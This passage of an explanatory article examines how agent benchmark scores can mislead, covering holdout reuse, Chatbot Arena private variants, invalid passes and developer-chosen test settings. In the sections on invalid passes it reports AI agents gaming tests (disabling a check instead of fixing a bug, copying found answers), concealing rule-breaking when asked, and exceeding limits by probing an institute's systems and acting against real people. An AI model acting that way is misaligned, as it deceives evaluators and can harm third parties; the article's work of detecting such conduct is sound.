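2. If the two rates differ by less than a threshold, the program returns the public rate. The developer learns only that the hidden rate is close to it.
3. If they differ by more, the program returns the hidden rate with random noise added, and deducts one from a budget.
4. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

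The program also adds noise to the threshold and to the comparison. The method comes from differential privacy, a way of releasing statistics that barely depend on any single record. Each record here is a task, so a developer learns almost nothing about any one task. The number of questions the program can safely answer grows exponentially with the size of the hidden set, as long as the number of times the developer overfits grows more slowly than the square of that size.

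Blum and Hardt's rule, the Ladder, is simpler. The tester keeps each developer's best score so far. If a new variant beats that score by more than a set margin, the tester releases the new score, rounded to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise the tester repeats the old score. The developer can't tell a slightly better variant from a much worse one, so it can't tune its variants to small fluctuations in the score.

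Another version of the Ladder calculates the margin from the data. It compares the new variant with the best earlier one on each task, and requires the average difference to be more than one standard error above zero. On a test of 100 tasks, if the new variant passes 8 that the earlier one failed and fails 4 that the earlier one passed, the improvement is 4 points and the margin is about 3.5, so the tester releases the score. With 7 gained and 5 lost, the improvement is only 2 points, so the developer sees no change.

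In the simulated attack, this version kept the error within the range expected from chance. Blum and Hardt also applied it to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition on photo quality. The rankings were almost the same as Kaggle's, so the rule did little harm to honest competitors.

### What the guarantees mean for 100 tasks

For the Ladder with a fixed margin *η*, Blum and Hardt prove that after *t* submissions on *n* tasks, the chance that the released score is wrong by more than *ε* + *η* is at most

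exp( −2*ε*²*n* + (1/*η* + 2) · log(4*t*/*η*) + 1 )

The first term helps the tester and grows with the number of tasks. The second grows as the margin shrinks, because a small margin lets the developer receive more new scores. With 100 tasks and 27 submissions, even the best margin guarantees only that the released score is within about 70 points of the true score, at 95% confidence. Guaranteeing that it is within 10 points would take roughly 30,000 tasks.

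The reusable holdout does worse at this size. With the same 27 variants, 10 points and 95%, the theorem of Dwork and colleagues requires more than a million hidden tasks, even with a budget of one. The theorem's constants are loose, so a sharper proof would probably lower that number, but it is unlikely to bring it down to 100.

The theorems behind these figures cover every possible strategy, including deliberate attacks. Most developers behave far better, so a score on 100 tasks need not be wrong by 70 points. But a tester who uses either method on a small test can't cite the theorems as proof that the score is accurate. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can bring the worst-case error below the order of √(log *k* / *n*) for *k* submissions, so a cleverer rule can't make a small test safe. The Ladder may also overfit severely on small samples because of a flaw reported in *Reducing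 overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016).

A blunter method from Dwork and colleagues does work with 100 tasks. The tester answers only yes or no, and stops after a fixed number of yeses. Suppose the tester says yes if a variant passed at least 65 of the 100 tasks, and stops after the first yes. A variant with a true pass rate of 50% gets a yes about 0.18% of the time. Until the first yes, every answer is no, so the developer could have planned its sequence of variants before the test began. The chance that any of 27 such variants gets a yes is therefore at most 27 × 0.18%, or about 5%, however the developer chooses them.

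However, the developer learns very little. A variant that had really improved from 50% to 60% would get a yes only about 18% of the time. The method suits a tester that wants to confirm a large claimed improvement, but it is useless for everyday development.

### Evidence from image tests and competitions

Researchers have reused some test sets for years without the damage that is possible in theory. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) and *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) checked for this damage in two image-recognition tests. Both papers built new test sets by following the original procedures as closely as possible, then ran existing models on them.

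Accuracy fell noticeably on the new images, but the models stayed in almost the same order, and every point of improvement on the old ImageNet test corresponded to more than a point on the new one. If the best models had gained their lead by adapting to the old images, that lead should have shrunk. The researchers concluded that accuracy fell because the new images were slightly harder, not because repeated use of the old test had led to overfitting.

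Kaggle offers a similar check because it ranks teams on a public part of the hidden data during a competition and on a private part at the end. A 2019 study of Kaggle competitions by Roelofs and colleagues found little overfitting of this kind. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) likewise reports that public and private scores generally rise and fall together, though with considerable variance.

*Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes an exception, a particle-physics competition with nearly 2,000 participants. The team leading the public leaderboard had adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score. Its public results had a sharp peak that was absent from its private results, and it finished eighth.

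Overfitting is hard to recognise when the private test set is small. *MS MARCO* (2021), a study of a test for search engines, compared rankings on 5,793 public queries with rankings on 45 private ones. The public leader placed third or fourth on average on the private queries, depending on the measure. Overfitting could explain the drop, but so could chance, because ranks vary a lot with only 45 queries.

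The reassuring results don't transfer easily to agents, mainly because agent tests are much smaller. ImageNet's usual test set has 50,000 images. At 75% accuracy the standard error is about 0.2 points, so the best of 27 equal models would score only about 0.4 points too high. The same selection on 100 agent tasks could add 10 points. The ImageNet retests could hardly have detected an effect of 0.4 points, and they provide little evidence about an effect 25 times larger.

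Other differences could make reuse either less or more harmful. Blum and Hardt suggest that reuse often does little harm because people only check whether a new version is clearly better than the last, so they unknowingly follow something like the Ladder. Agent developers may do the same. Close variants of one model will also make strongly correlated errors, which limits the gain from picking the best. But cost no longer limits reuse much. At a few hundred dollars a run, testing 27 variants on the 82 tasks of Harbor-Index would cost around $10,000.

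Developers can also easily choose between designs based on noise. In one of Terminal-Bench's comparisons on Harbor-Index, GPT-5.5 solved 24.7% of the tasks with its own harness and 21.2% with Terminus-2. If the two harnesses were equally good, a gap at least that large would still arise by chance about 60% of the time. Using such gaps to decide 20 design questions would be roughly like the example with 20 changes.

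Reuse could therefore plausibly cause errors of several points on small agent tests. A test maker could measure these errors by running the leading agents on an unused, matched test set and checking whether their leads shrink.

### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

The most detailed public case of repeated private testing involves chatbots rather than agents. On Chatbot Arena, anyone can type a prompt, read replies from two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each chatbot *i* a strength *π*ᵢ and sets its chance of beating chatbot *j* at *π*ᵢ / (*π*ᵢ + *π*ⱼ). A chatbot that leads another by 100 points on the site's scale should beat it about 64% of the time.

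*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied about 2 million of these contests between January 2024 and April 2025, covering 243 models from 42 companies and laboratories. It found that some companies tested several unreleased variants at once and published only the one they preferred. The researchers identified these anonymous models by asking each one who had made it and looking for consistent answers, a method they admit is approximate.

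From January to March 2025, *The Leaderboard Illusion* counted 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google. The startup Reka had one, and academic laboratories had none. Meta had another 16 on the site's separate leaderboard for images. The paper's conference abstract does not name Meta but adds that the company with 27 variants then published one model, which took second place.

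#### Unequal access to data

A company whose model takes part in a contest can also collect the user's prompt. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%. Part of the difference comes from how often the site showed each model. A model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of contests on its busiest day, compared with 3.3% for a model from Reka.

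Testing more variants also collects more prompts. When the researchers went from one variant to three, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. These prompts are useful for later tests because 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 were repeated word for word in January. A hidden test can therefore become familiar even if it uses fresh questions.

The site had also stopped, or nearly stopped, showing 205 of the 243 models to users, although its official list of retired models had only 47 names. Removing models can distort the ranking of those that remain. In a simulation with four models, the types of prompts changed halfway through. Retiring one model at that point changed the final ranking, because the retired model's old results no longer reflected the questions users were asking.

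#### The experiments

Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a model from Cohere, without telling the site. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,059 and 1,097, and nine models ranked between them.

They also trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, varying the share of Chatbot Arena data in the final stage of training. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, with another model as the judge.

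| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard against Llama 3.1 8B | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while scores on a test of general knowledge stayed level or fell slightly. One would expect this if training on the site's data mostly taught the model to suit the site's users, though a single general test can't rule out wider benefits.

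Finally, the paper uses a simulation to estimate how much a company gains by choosing the best of many variants. Its estimates are inconsistent, with about 100 points for 10 variants in the summary of results and about 50 points for 20 in the main text.

#### Arena's reply

Arena, which runs the site, disputed much of this. It argued that the simulation had nothing to do with real scores, because the researchers had chosen the spread between variants arbitrarily. It estimated the advantage at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and said this would shrink towards zero as new votes came in.

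That estimate looks reasonable as the effect of luck alone. With 3,000 votes against equally strong opponents, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, and the highest of 50 such scores averages about 14 points too high. If the winner then collects another 3,000 votes, that average excess halves. The steady supply of new votes works like the retest on fresh tasks, which a fixed set of 100 hidden tasks can't provide.

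Arena also correctly pointed out that the scores of the identical copies had overlapping error margins, and the gap of 17 points is unremarkable. But this doesn't address the researchers' point that a company allowed to publish either score will choose the higher one.

On fairness, Arena said that its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for. It had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. Arena also objected to the study's claim that open models received only 8.8% of the data, and said the true figure was 40.9%. Most of the gap between these figures comes from different definitions. The study's figure of about 9% covers only fully open-source models, and adding its 29.7% for models with downloadable weights makes almost 39%.

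Arena had a stronger case about the training experiment. ArenaHard has no human voters, so a doubled win rate there doesn't show how far a model would rise on Arena's site.

Both sides had an interest in the outcome. Arena was defending its own product, and many of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They began the study because they thought the site was showing one of their models too rarely.

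Fresh votes remove the effect of luck on a variant's score, but not the effect of its fit to the voters' tastes. Arena sees that fit as a benefit, since a good benchmark should help companies find the models people prefer. But the score can mislead readers who take it as evidence of something broader, or customers who get a different model from the one tested. Both problems were possible with Llama 4. In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena then added the version that Meta had released to the public.

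#### The later policy

Singh and colleagues wanted the site to publish every score, including those of private variants, and to limit the number of variants, for example to three at a time. Arena's policy of 30 April 2026 requires neither. Developers may test several variants, subject to the site's capacity, and receive the results privately. They can also withdraw an unreleased model during testing.

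Other parts of the policy address the criticism. If a company releases a model after testing it anonymously, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the model after its release. Arena keeps a public list of retired models, and nobody can stop the test of a public model once it has begun. These rules deal reasonably well with lucky scores. But readers still cannot learn how many variants a company tried, and Arena still shares conversations with companies that test unreleased models.

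### Rules for reusing a hidden agent test

A tester with 300 hidden tasks could use 200 repeatedly as a working set and keep 100 for a final score. At a pass rate of 50%, the standard error would be 3.5 percentage points on the working set and 5 on the final set. The following rules would limit both lucky selection and adaptive reuse.

1. **Limit submissions.** The tester sets a maximum for each company and each release before testing starts, and counts all the company's teams and accounts together. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows why: under the Ladder, the number of tasks needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts a competitor holds.
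2. **Log every run.** The log includes abandoned and crashed runs, with the date, the agent's version and the score. The tester decides in advance which faults justify a rerun, since otherwise a developer may discover faults mainly in runs that went badly. Whoever publishes a score also publishes the number of variants tested.
3. **Release coarse scores.** On the working set, the tester gives a new score only if it beats the developer's best by at least one standard error, and rounds it to a step of about that size. The developer gets no results for individual tasks. This won't provide a useful guarantee at 200 tasks, but it hides the small differences that do most to encourage overfitting.
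4. **Keep the final set unused.** The developer names the variant it will release before anyone runs the final set. The tester runs that variant once, with as many attempts per task as it planned beforehand, and publishes the result even if it is disappointing. If the developer can try again with another variant after a poor result, the final set becomes a second working set.
5. **Retire tasks on a schedule.** After a release, the 100 final tasks move to the working set, the 100 oldest working tasks become public, and the tester writes 100 new ones. The tester shouldn't wait for a gap between working and final scores to show that the working set has worn out, because with sets this small even 10 points of overfitting might not be statistically significant.

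## Checking that an agent earned its passes

Limits on reuse protect a score from lucky selection, but they do not check whether the agent earned each pass. A model without tools can answer a question only from what it learned in training, or by guessing. An agent can also use its tools to reach a correct result, sometimes without using the skill that the tester wants to measure. A scorer that checks only the result still counts these passes.

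### How an agent can pass without doing the task

An agent can pass a test by finding the solution online, which is called search-time contamination. CAISI gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a hacking puzzle from an old competition, and the model found a published walkthrough and submitted the answer. This can happen even if the model never saw the task in training, because it finds the answer during the test.

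An agent can also pass a test by reading a solution left in its environment. CAISI accidentally included the answer to one puzzle in a settings file that agents could open, and some agents found it.

Finally, an agent can get a passing score without doing the task. For example, OpenAI's o4-mini had to repair a bug that made a check inside a program fail, but it disabled the check instead of fixing the bug.

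All three lead to an invalid pass, one that the agent gets without the ability the test should measure. CAISI judges validity by the evaluator's intent, so a pass can be invalid even if the agent broke no written rule and didn't understand that it was taking a shortcut. It adds that loopholes make comparisons unfair by penalising models that stick to the spirit of the instructions.

### What two government institutes found

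In December 2025, CAISI published the results of a search of its old test logs for invalid passes. AI reviewers flagged suspicious runs, and people confirmed each invalid pass.

| Benchmark | Tasks | How the agent passed | Cases found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | 40 | Found the answer online | GPT-5: 3, o3: 1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 498 | Looked up a later version of the code | o3: 2 |
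| SWE-bench Verified | 498 | Satisfied the tests without a general repair | o4-mini: 5 |
| CVE-Bench, CAISI's version (attacks on a server) | 15 | Caused the required effect without using the specified flaw | Several, by five models |

Five invalid passes on SWE-bench Verified add only 1 percentage point to o4-mini's score, but on a test of 15 tasks, a single loophole can add almost 7 points. Unsuccessful attempts to get an invalid pass were much more common. All 14 models in one comparison tried to guess the answer to at least one Cybench puzzle, and none guessed right.

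*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published by the UK's AISI in July 2026, reports that all the newer models the institute checked tried to break the rules of its hacking tests. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, which took the figures from the institute's charts. The true rates may be higher because the AI monitor misses some attempts.

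AISI saw no clear link between a model's ability and how often it tried to cheat. CAISI cites an experiment by Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic in which more capable models generally cheated more. But that experiment used impossible tasks, which an agent can pass only by cheating, while on solvable tasks a more capable model has less need to cheat.

### Answers found during a web search

Research agents, which search the web over many steps before answering, are especially exposed to search-time contamination. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested one such agent, Tongyi Deep Research, on six sets of medical questions. The paper looked for search results that pointed to benchmark material, pages that contained the question or its source, and pages that contained both the question and the answer.

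On MedMCQA, an older set of exam questions, the agent came across the answer to nearly a quarter of the questions. On the other five sets, this happened for 1 to 8%. The agent usually adopted an answer once it had seen one. When a MedMCQA answer turned up, the agent's current answer was right 19% of the time, and one step later it was right 79% of the time. (The first figure is somewhat too low, because Wang and colleagues counted steps without any answer as wrong.)

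The effect on overall scores was much smaller. Wang and colleagues put it at up to 4% on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test. That matches the gap between the agent's score on all 149 questions, 24.8%, and its score on the 77 with no sign of a leak, 20.8%. But the agent saw a leaked answer to only three of the 149. If it had failed all three without the leaks, it would have scored 22.8%. The rest of the gap may only mean that the 77 questions were harder on average.

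Even a very high leak rate may not inflate a score much. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, another exam set. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without.

Restricting the search to reputable sources isn't a reliable defence either. The commercial agent Valyu, which seems to search curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, had no leaks on the same 100 questions, but its leak rate was 78% on a test written from PubMed articles.

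### Shortcuts that the test allows

A suspicious action doesn't always lead to an invalid pass. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) requires evidence that the test made a shortcut available, that the agent used it, and that the scorer gave credit for the result. An agent that opens a hidden file but doesn't use it in its solution hasn't affected its score. The scorer can also be wrong when the agent does nothing to exploit it. WildClawBench, a test of long everyday tasks, gave full marks to an empty submission.

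Shao and colleagues used a language model to look for this chain of evidence in 2,385 transcripts from 15 benchmarks. On 53 transcripts that people had labelled, 94% of the model's findings were correct, but it caught only 76% of the real cases.

The share of passes that depended on a shortcut varied widely between groups of transcripts. On Frontier Science, a set of research questions, 331 of 494 passes (67%) depended on one, mostly because the agent found the paper behind the question and copied its solution. On AutoLab, a set of research and optimisation tasks, 24 of 36 passes (67%) did. No other group exceeded 22%, and five groups had no cases.

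These figures can't be used to rank the benchmarks, because five of the groups contained only transcripts that had already looked suspicious. Four of the five clean groups came from internal test suites, and some of the researchers work at Tencent, which develops its own models. Private tasks may well leak less, but outsiders can't check that result.

Whether a Frontier Science pass is valid evidence, like any score, depends on what it is used to show. If an agent passes by copying a published solution, the pass is poor evidence that it can derive a result, but fair evidence that it can find and use the literature.

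Shao and colleagues compared scores with and without the shortcut in five cases. The scores differed by 0.45 to 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. Because the researchers chose cases where a comparison was possible, the figures show how wrong a single result can be, not how inflated an average benchmark score is.

### Whether the agent needed the answer

An agent that comes across an answer might have solved the task anyway. In *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*, Luo and Peng (2026) tested for this by planting answers. They gave three small models 135 questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. Each model attempted every question with only the permitted sources, then with an added source that stated the correct answer, and then with the same source stating a wrong answer.

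| Model | Permitted sources only | Correct answer added | Wrong answer added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.0% | 70.9% | 45.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 67.0% | 83.9% | 60.0% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 72.0% | 83.3% | 64.3% |

Scores were 19 to 26 points higher when the source stated the correct answer than when it stated the wrong one, so the models relied on what it said. Part of that difference arose because the wrong answer lowered scores. The correct answer raised them by 11 to 18 points compared with the permitted sources alone.

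Having the correct answer available also distorted the comparison between models. The larger Qwen model led the smaller one by 5.0 points when they had only the permitted sources, but the lead disappeared when the correct answer was available, because the smaller model had more wrong answers left to fix.

Luo and Peng also tried a simple detector that looks for one source containing both the question and the agent's answer. At least 93% of the time, it ranked a pass that depended on the planted source as more suspicious than an honest pass. Then they split the answer between two sources, neither of which was enough alone. The two models they tested still scored 12 to 15 points higher with the correct information than with the wrong information. But the detector ranked the passes correctly only 38% and 14% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Searching transcripts for the answer would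 therefore miss agents that piece it together. Luo and Peng used one set of questions and planted every leak themselves, so their results don't show how often this happens in real tests.

### Four checks on recorded passes

The strictest of these studies came out in October 2026. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, ran five agents on 108 professional tasks from a benchmark called Agents' Last Exam, then checked each recorded result in four ways:

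- Does the benchmark's own scorer give the same verdict when it runs again on the saved output?
- Can the reviewer trace the values in the answer to a computation that the agent ran or a source that it read?
- Does the agent's closing report match what happened?
- Does the result stay in the same band (pass, partial or fail) over five new runs?

For the last check, the team compared all five agents on 50 of the tasks. Depending on the agent, between 18% (GPT-5.6 Sol) and 46% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) of these tasks didn't stay in one band. Of the agents' 84 recorded passes on the 50 tasks, only 19 (22.6%) cleared all four checks.

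The other 65 passes weren't necessarily invalid. An agent that solves a task 90% of the time has a 41% chance of failing at least once in five runs. The task would then count as unstable, even though the original pass was genuine. Measured stability also varies. In a separate set of runs on 87 tasks, 25% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's results changed band, compared with 46% on the 50 tasks drawn from those 87.

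The second check is better evidence of whether an agent earned its pass. It found no traceable work behind 1 of 22 passes by Claude Opus 5 and 10 of 21 by GPT-5.6 Sol. Sediqin and colleagues read every case it flagged for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.6, including failed runs, and confirmed them all. But the check is easy to evade. When the team planted correct answers in clean runs, the check caught 36 of 38 that had no source, but only 2 of 45 that the agent's own code had written out.

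On Terminal-Bench 4.0, 76 of the 180 recorded passes met the same four checks. The main problem was instability, which affected 68 of the passes. Tests of a finished program give an agent fewer answer values to copy or invent, but the check on values can't detect code written only to satisfy the tests.

### A review procedure

The tester should decide what makes a pass invalid before seeing any results, and should tell the agent the rules. CAISI found that its instructions had been both too loose and too strict. It hadn't told agents that they had to use the specified flaw on CVE-Bench, but it had banned them from looking up any further information, even source code that a human expert would normally consult.

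The rule also has to state what happens to an invalid pass. CAISI suggests discarding such runs if they are rare and counting them as failures if they are common. An agent that passes 50 of 100 tasks, with 5 of those passes invalid, scores 45% if the 5 count as failures and 47.4% if they are discarded. A tester that decides after seeing the results can therefore pick the score it prefers. Counting invalid passes as failures is the safer default, because it gives nobody a reason to leave loopholes open. Rerunning the task with the loophole closed is better, since the agent may be able to do it honestly.

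Next, the tester removes old solutions from the environment and restricts the network. CAISI now runs coding tests offline, but it lets agents in hacking tests install software and use a list of approved sites. Blocking too much can hide real ability, because professionals also look things up. If the test needs the open internet, the tester should record and watch the traffic. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, unusual data transfers in July 2026 led the institute to discover that agents in a hacking test had acted against real people and organisations.

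After the run, AI reviewers can read every passing transcript. In CAISI's system, several models receive the transcript, the score, the intended solution and a list of known shortcuts with examples. Each reports its confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI looks at cases that average at least 5. Giving the reviewers the intended solution made them much more reliable. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) warns that nobody has established how much less reliable such reviewers become as transcripts get longer, or how much their verdicts vary between runs.

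People should therefore also read a random sample, including passes that the AI reviewers cleared. The sample has to be fairly large. If 3% of passes are invalid, someone who reads 20 passes has a 54% chance of finding no invalid ones, and would need to read about 100 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. The sample should also include a few failed runs, because they can reveal faulty tasks.

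Checking whether an agent earned a pass requires looking at what it did, not just at its explanation. The models AISI tested didn't consistently admit to breaking rules when asked, and they described the action as wrong in fewer than half of cases. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7 gave no written reasoning for 87% of its attempts to cheat.

Some patterns appear only when a reviewer compares many runs. DebugML's tool Meerkat groups similar transcripts and searches across them. It uncovered widespread cheating by developers on a leading agent benchmark.

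A second scorer can catch unearned passes that look normal in the transcript. On a coding task, it could run extra tests with different values, which would fail a program written to fit the original values. Rerunning the original scorer can reveal damaged or inconsistent results, but that scorer will accept the same bad solution again.

Finally, the tester should repeat the runs for all tasks or a random selection of them. Repeating only the passes would make the agent look worse than it is, because this would correct some lucky passes but no unlucky failures. Sediqin and colleagues saw that recorded passes tended to be an agent's better runs and recorded failures its worse ones.

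Adding a few deliberately impossible tasks would take little effort. Any pass on one of them is invalid, so they test both the agent and the reviewers. They need to run in a secure environment, though. When AISI accidentally gave an agent an impossible task, the agent tried to get into the institute's own test systems from a service on the open internet.

### What outsiders can check

Public transcripts let outsiders find faults in a test. The makers of SWE-bench publish the logs behind their leaderboard, so when users discovered that agents could read later fixes in a project's edit history, anyone could check which results this had affected. CAISI learned from other testers' transcripts that they had run the same benchmark without internet access, which CAISI's own agents had. Sediqin and colleagues could audit 180 passes on Terminal-Bench without asking any developer for permission.

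Outsiders also catch invalid passes caused by developers, who have more to gain from a high score than their agents do. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard integrity update* describes one company whose agent contained stored solutions and another that gave its agent the test files, which the company said was an accident. The benchmark's makers removed both from the leaderboard. They now require a transcript for every pass, use an AI judge to review the transcripts, and score invalid passes as 0. Developers can challenge a verdict, and the makers promised to publish the judge so that developers can check their results before submitting them.

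Publishing transcripts reveals hidden tasks, so readers of a confidential test usually have to trust the tester's account. AISI says it manually reviews the transcripts behind all its published capability results and that, as far as it knows, no undetected cheating has inflated them. No tester can count the cases it missed, so the value of this assurance depends on the quality of the review. AISI also lacked full access to the reasoning of two of the OpenAI models, and it warns that faster release schedules may leave outside testers too little time for such reviews. It notes that cheating has already significantly affected one evaluation, METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol.

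A tester can publish full transcripts for some tasks and keep the rest secret. CAISI recommends publishing a representative subset. The tester should choose the subset at random, since it could otherwise pick the cleanest runs, and should retire those tasks once their transcripts are public.

Redacted transcripts expose less. The tester could remove the instruction, the files and the solution, but leave the order of the agent's actions, the sites it contacted and the kinds of files it opened. Readers could then detect many online lookups, but not a program written to fit the test's values, because they would need to see both the program and the values.

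Independent reviewers who sign a confidentiality agreement can see everything, as in an audit of secret tasks. They need the intended solutions as well as the transcripts, and they should be free to choose which runs to read and to publish the number of invalid passes they find.

Testers can publish the number of passes they rejected while revealing almost nothing secret about the test. For example, a tester might report that the agent passed 52 of 100 tasks and that reviewers read all 52 transcripts. They rejected three passes because the agent found the answers online and one because it satisfied the scorer without doing the task, which lowers the score to 48%. If reviewers read only 30 randomly chosen passes and find nothing wrong, the true share of invalid passes could still be almost 10%.

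Reviewers may find few invalid passes because there were few or because they reviewed carelessly, so testers who look harder may seem to run worse tests. To correct for this, a tester can mix some known invalid passes into the transcripts and publish how many of them the reviewers caught.

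## When a developer tests its own agent

An agent's score depends on the test settings, even if every pass is legitimate. A developer that tests its own agent chooses these settings, so it can bias the result without publishing any false numbers.

### Two opposing incentives

Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* that high benchmark scores help AI companies win customers and sometimes hire engineers. Tests of dangerous abilities create the opposite incentive, because a high score can bring delays and restrictions.

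In August 2026, OpenAI's internal tests couldn't rule out that a forthcoming model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the level of hacking ability the company calls Critical. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI then expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements. It released Astra in September and confirmed the Critical rating. The public version refuses to write even demonstration attacks, which makes it less useful to security professionals. OpenAI would have avoided some of these setbacks if its tests had placed Astra below the Critical threshold.

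Both incentives can apply to the same test. On its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI advertised a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. A developer has some reason to show off hacking skill because it attracts security customers. Developers are probably more tempted to find little skill at making biological weapons, since that skill attracts no legitimate customers.

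A developer can adjust most test settings in either direction:

| Choice | To raise a product score | To lower a danger score |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Test a special build that customers can't get | Test a version that refuses dangerous requests |
| Agent harness | Use one built for the model | Use a plain one and call it neutral |
| Effort | Try many settings and report the best | Try one setting with a simple prompt |
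| Tasks | Drop faulty tasks that the model fails | Drop tasks that are expensive to set up |
| Attempts | Count a task as solved if any attempt succeeds | Allow one attempt |
| Time and tokens | Remove the limits | Set tight limits |
| Comparison | Give rivals worse settings | Compare with a model that is already on sale |
| Omissions | Leave out benchmarks that rivals win | Leave out the tests that caused concern |

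There are also good reasons for many of these choices, which makes bias hard to prove. Deliberate under-testing is especially hard to detect because it looks the same as running out of time before a launch.

### Model version and safeguards

Meta's Llama 4 is the best-known case of a score from the wrong version of a model. Meta entered a customised model on Chatbot Arena, and it also faced reports that it had used an internal version to boost its benchmark results. According to Forlini, Meta denied this, but Yann LeCun, its former chief AI scientist, later said that the company had "fudged" the results.

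Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench also comes from a version that ordinary customers can't use, because OpenAI switched off the safeguards for the test. That makes sense for a test of how dangerous the model could be, since an attacker might get round the safeguards or steal the model. But a security company deciding whether to buy Astra needs a test of the version it would use. OpenAI discloses the difference, so a careful reader can tell what the score measures.

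### The harness gap on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grid puzzles of earlier ARC-AGI versions with simple 2D games that have no instructions. An agent has to discover the rules by playing, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people.

The ARC Prize Foundation's Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface. In July 2026, *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* argued that this interface held back OpenAI's models. After each action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only a record of moves with brief notes, so the model had to work out the game again at every turn. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

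OpenAI changed two settings to match its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning between actions. The other, called compaction, summarises a long conversation instead of cutting off its beginning. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

When Astra came out, ARC Prize tested it on the semi-private games with both the Standard harness and a Provider Adapter, which uses OpenAI's context management. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at each reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts:

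| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. The best adapter run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

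Both scores are accurate. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under the same conditions, and the adapter to measure how well a model works with the features its developer built for it. The adapter score is more relevant to a customer who plans to use those features. They are available to any customer, and OpenAI says they don't specifically target this benchmark.

OpenAI's comparison of Astra with other models is misleading because the scores come from different harnesses. Its launch table shows 99.9% for Astra, 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. According to a footnote, Astra used OpenAI's harness and Sol used the Standard one, although OpenAI had shown in July that its own harness roughly tripled Sol's score on the public games. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gives like-for-like scores of 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol,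 and TNW admits there that its own launch coverage repeated the misleading comparison. The article also reports that Opus 5 went from 30.2% to clearing every level with a harness from Nvidia. Astra's lead over Opus 5 in OpenAI's table is therefore weak evidence that it is the better model.

The same gap would matter even more in a danger test. If ARC-AGI-3 measured a dangerous skill and the developer had set the threshold at 80%, the choice of harness would have determined whether Astra crossed it. The higher score would be the relevant one, because an attacker could use the better harness.

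### Reasoning effort and extra instructions

Elicitation is the effort a tester puts into getting a model to perform as well as it can. It includes choosing the reasoning setting, writing the prompt and doing any practice runs to find out what works.

OpenAI's launch table gives each model's highest score at any reasoning effort. This rule favours lucky results, as does picking the best of many variants. On ARC-AGI-3 with the adapter, Astra scored best at high effort, 1.3 points above its score at maximum effort, a difference that may be due to chance. Forlini found a score of 98.6% in a draft that OpenAI sent to journalists, and one above 99.9% in the published version. Since 98.6% is also ARC Prize's result at maximum effort, OpenAI may simply have switched from reporting that setting to reporting the best of the six.

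Testing dangerous abilities at maximum reasoning effort makes sense because the aim is to find an upper bound. OpenAI did this in *GPT-5.6* (August 2026), a system card (the technical document that accompanies a model). The company tested safety, such as whether the model gives harmful answers, at the lowest effort offered to users, because that covers most use. This is a reasonable way to estimate everyday behaviour, but it doesn't show whether the model is as safe at higher effort.

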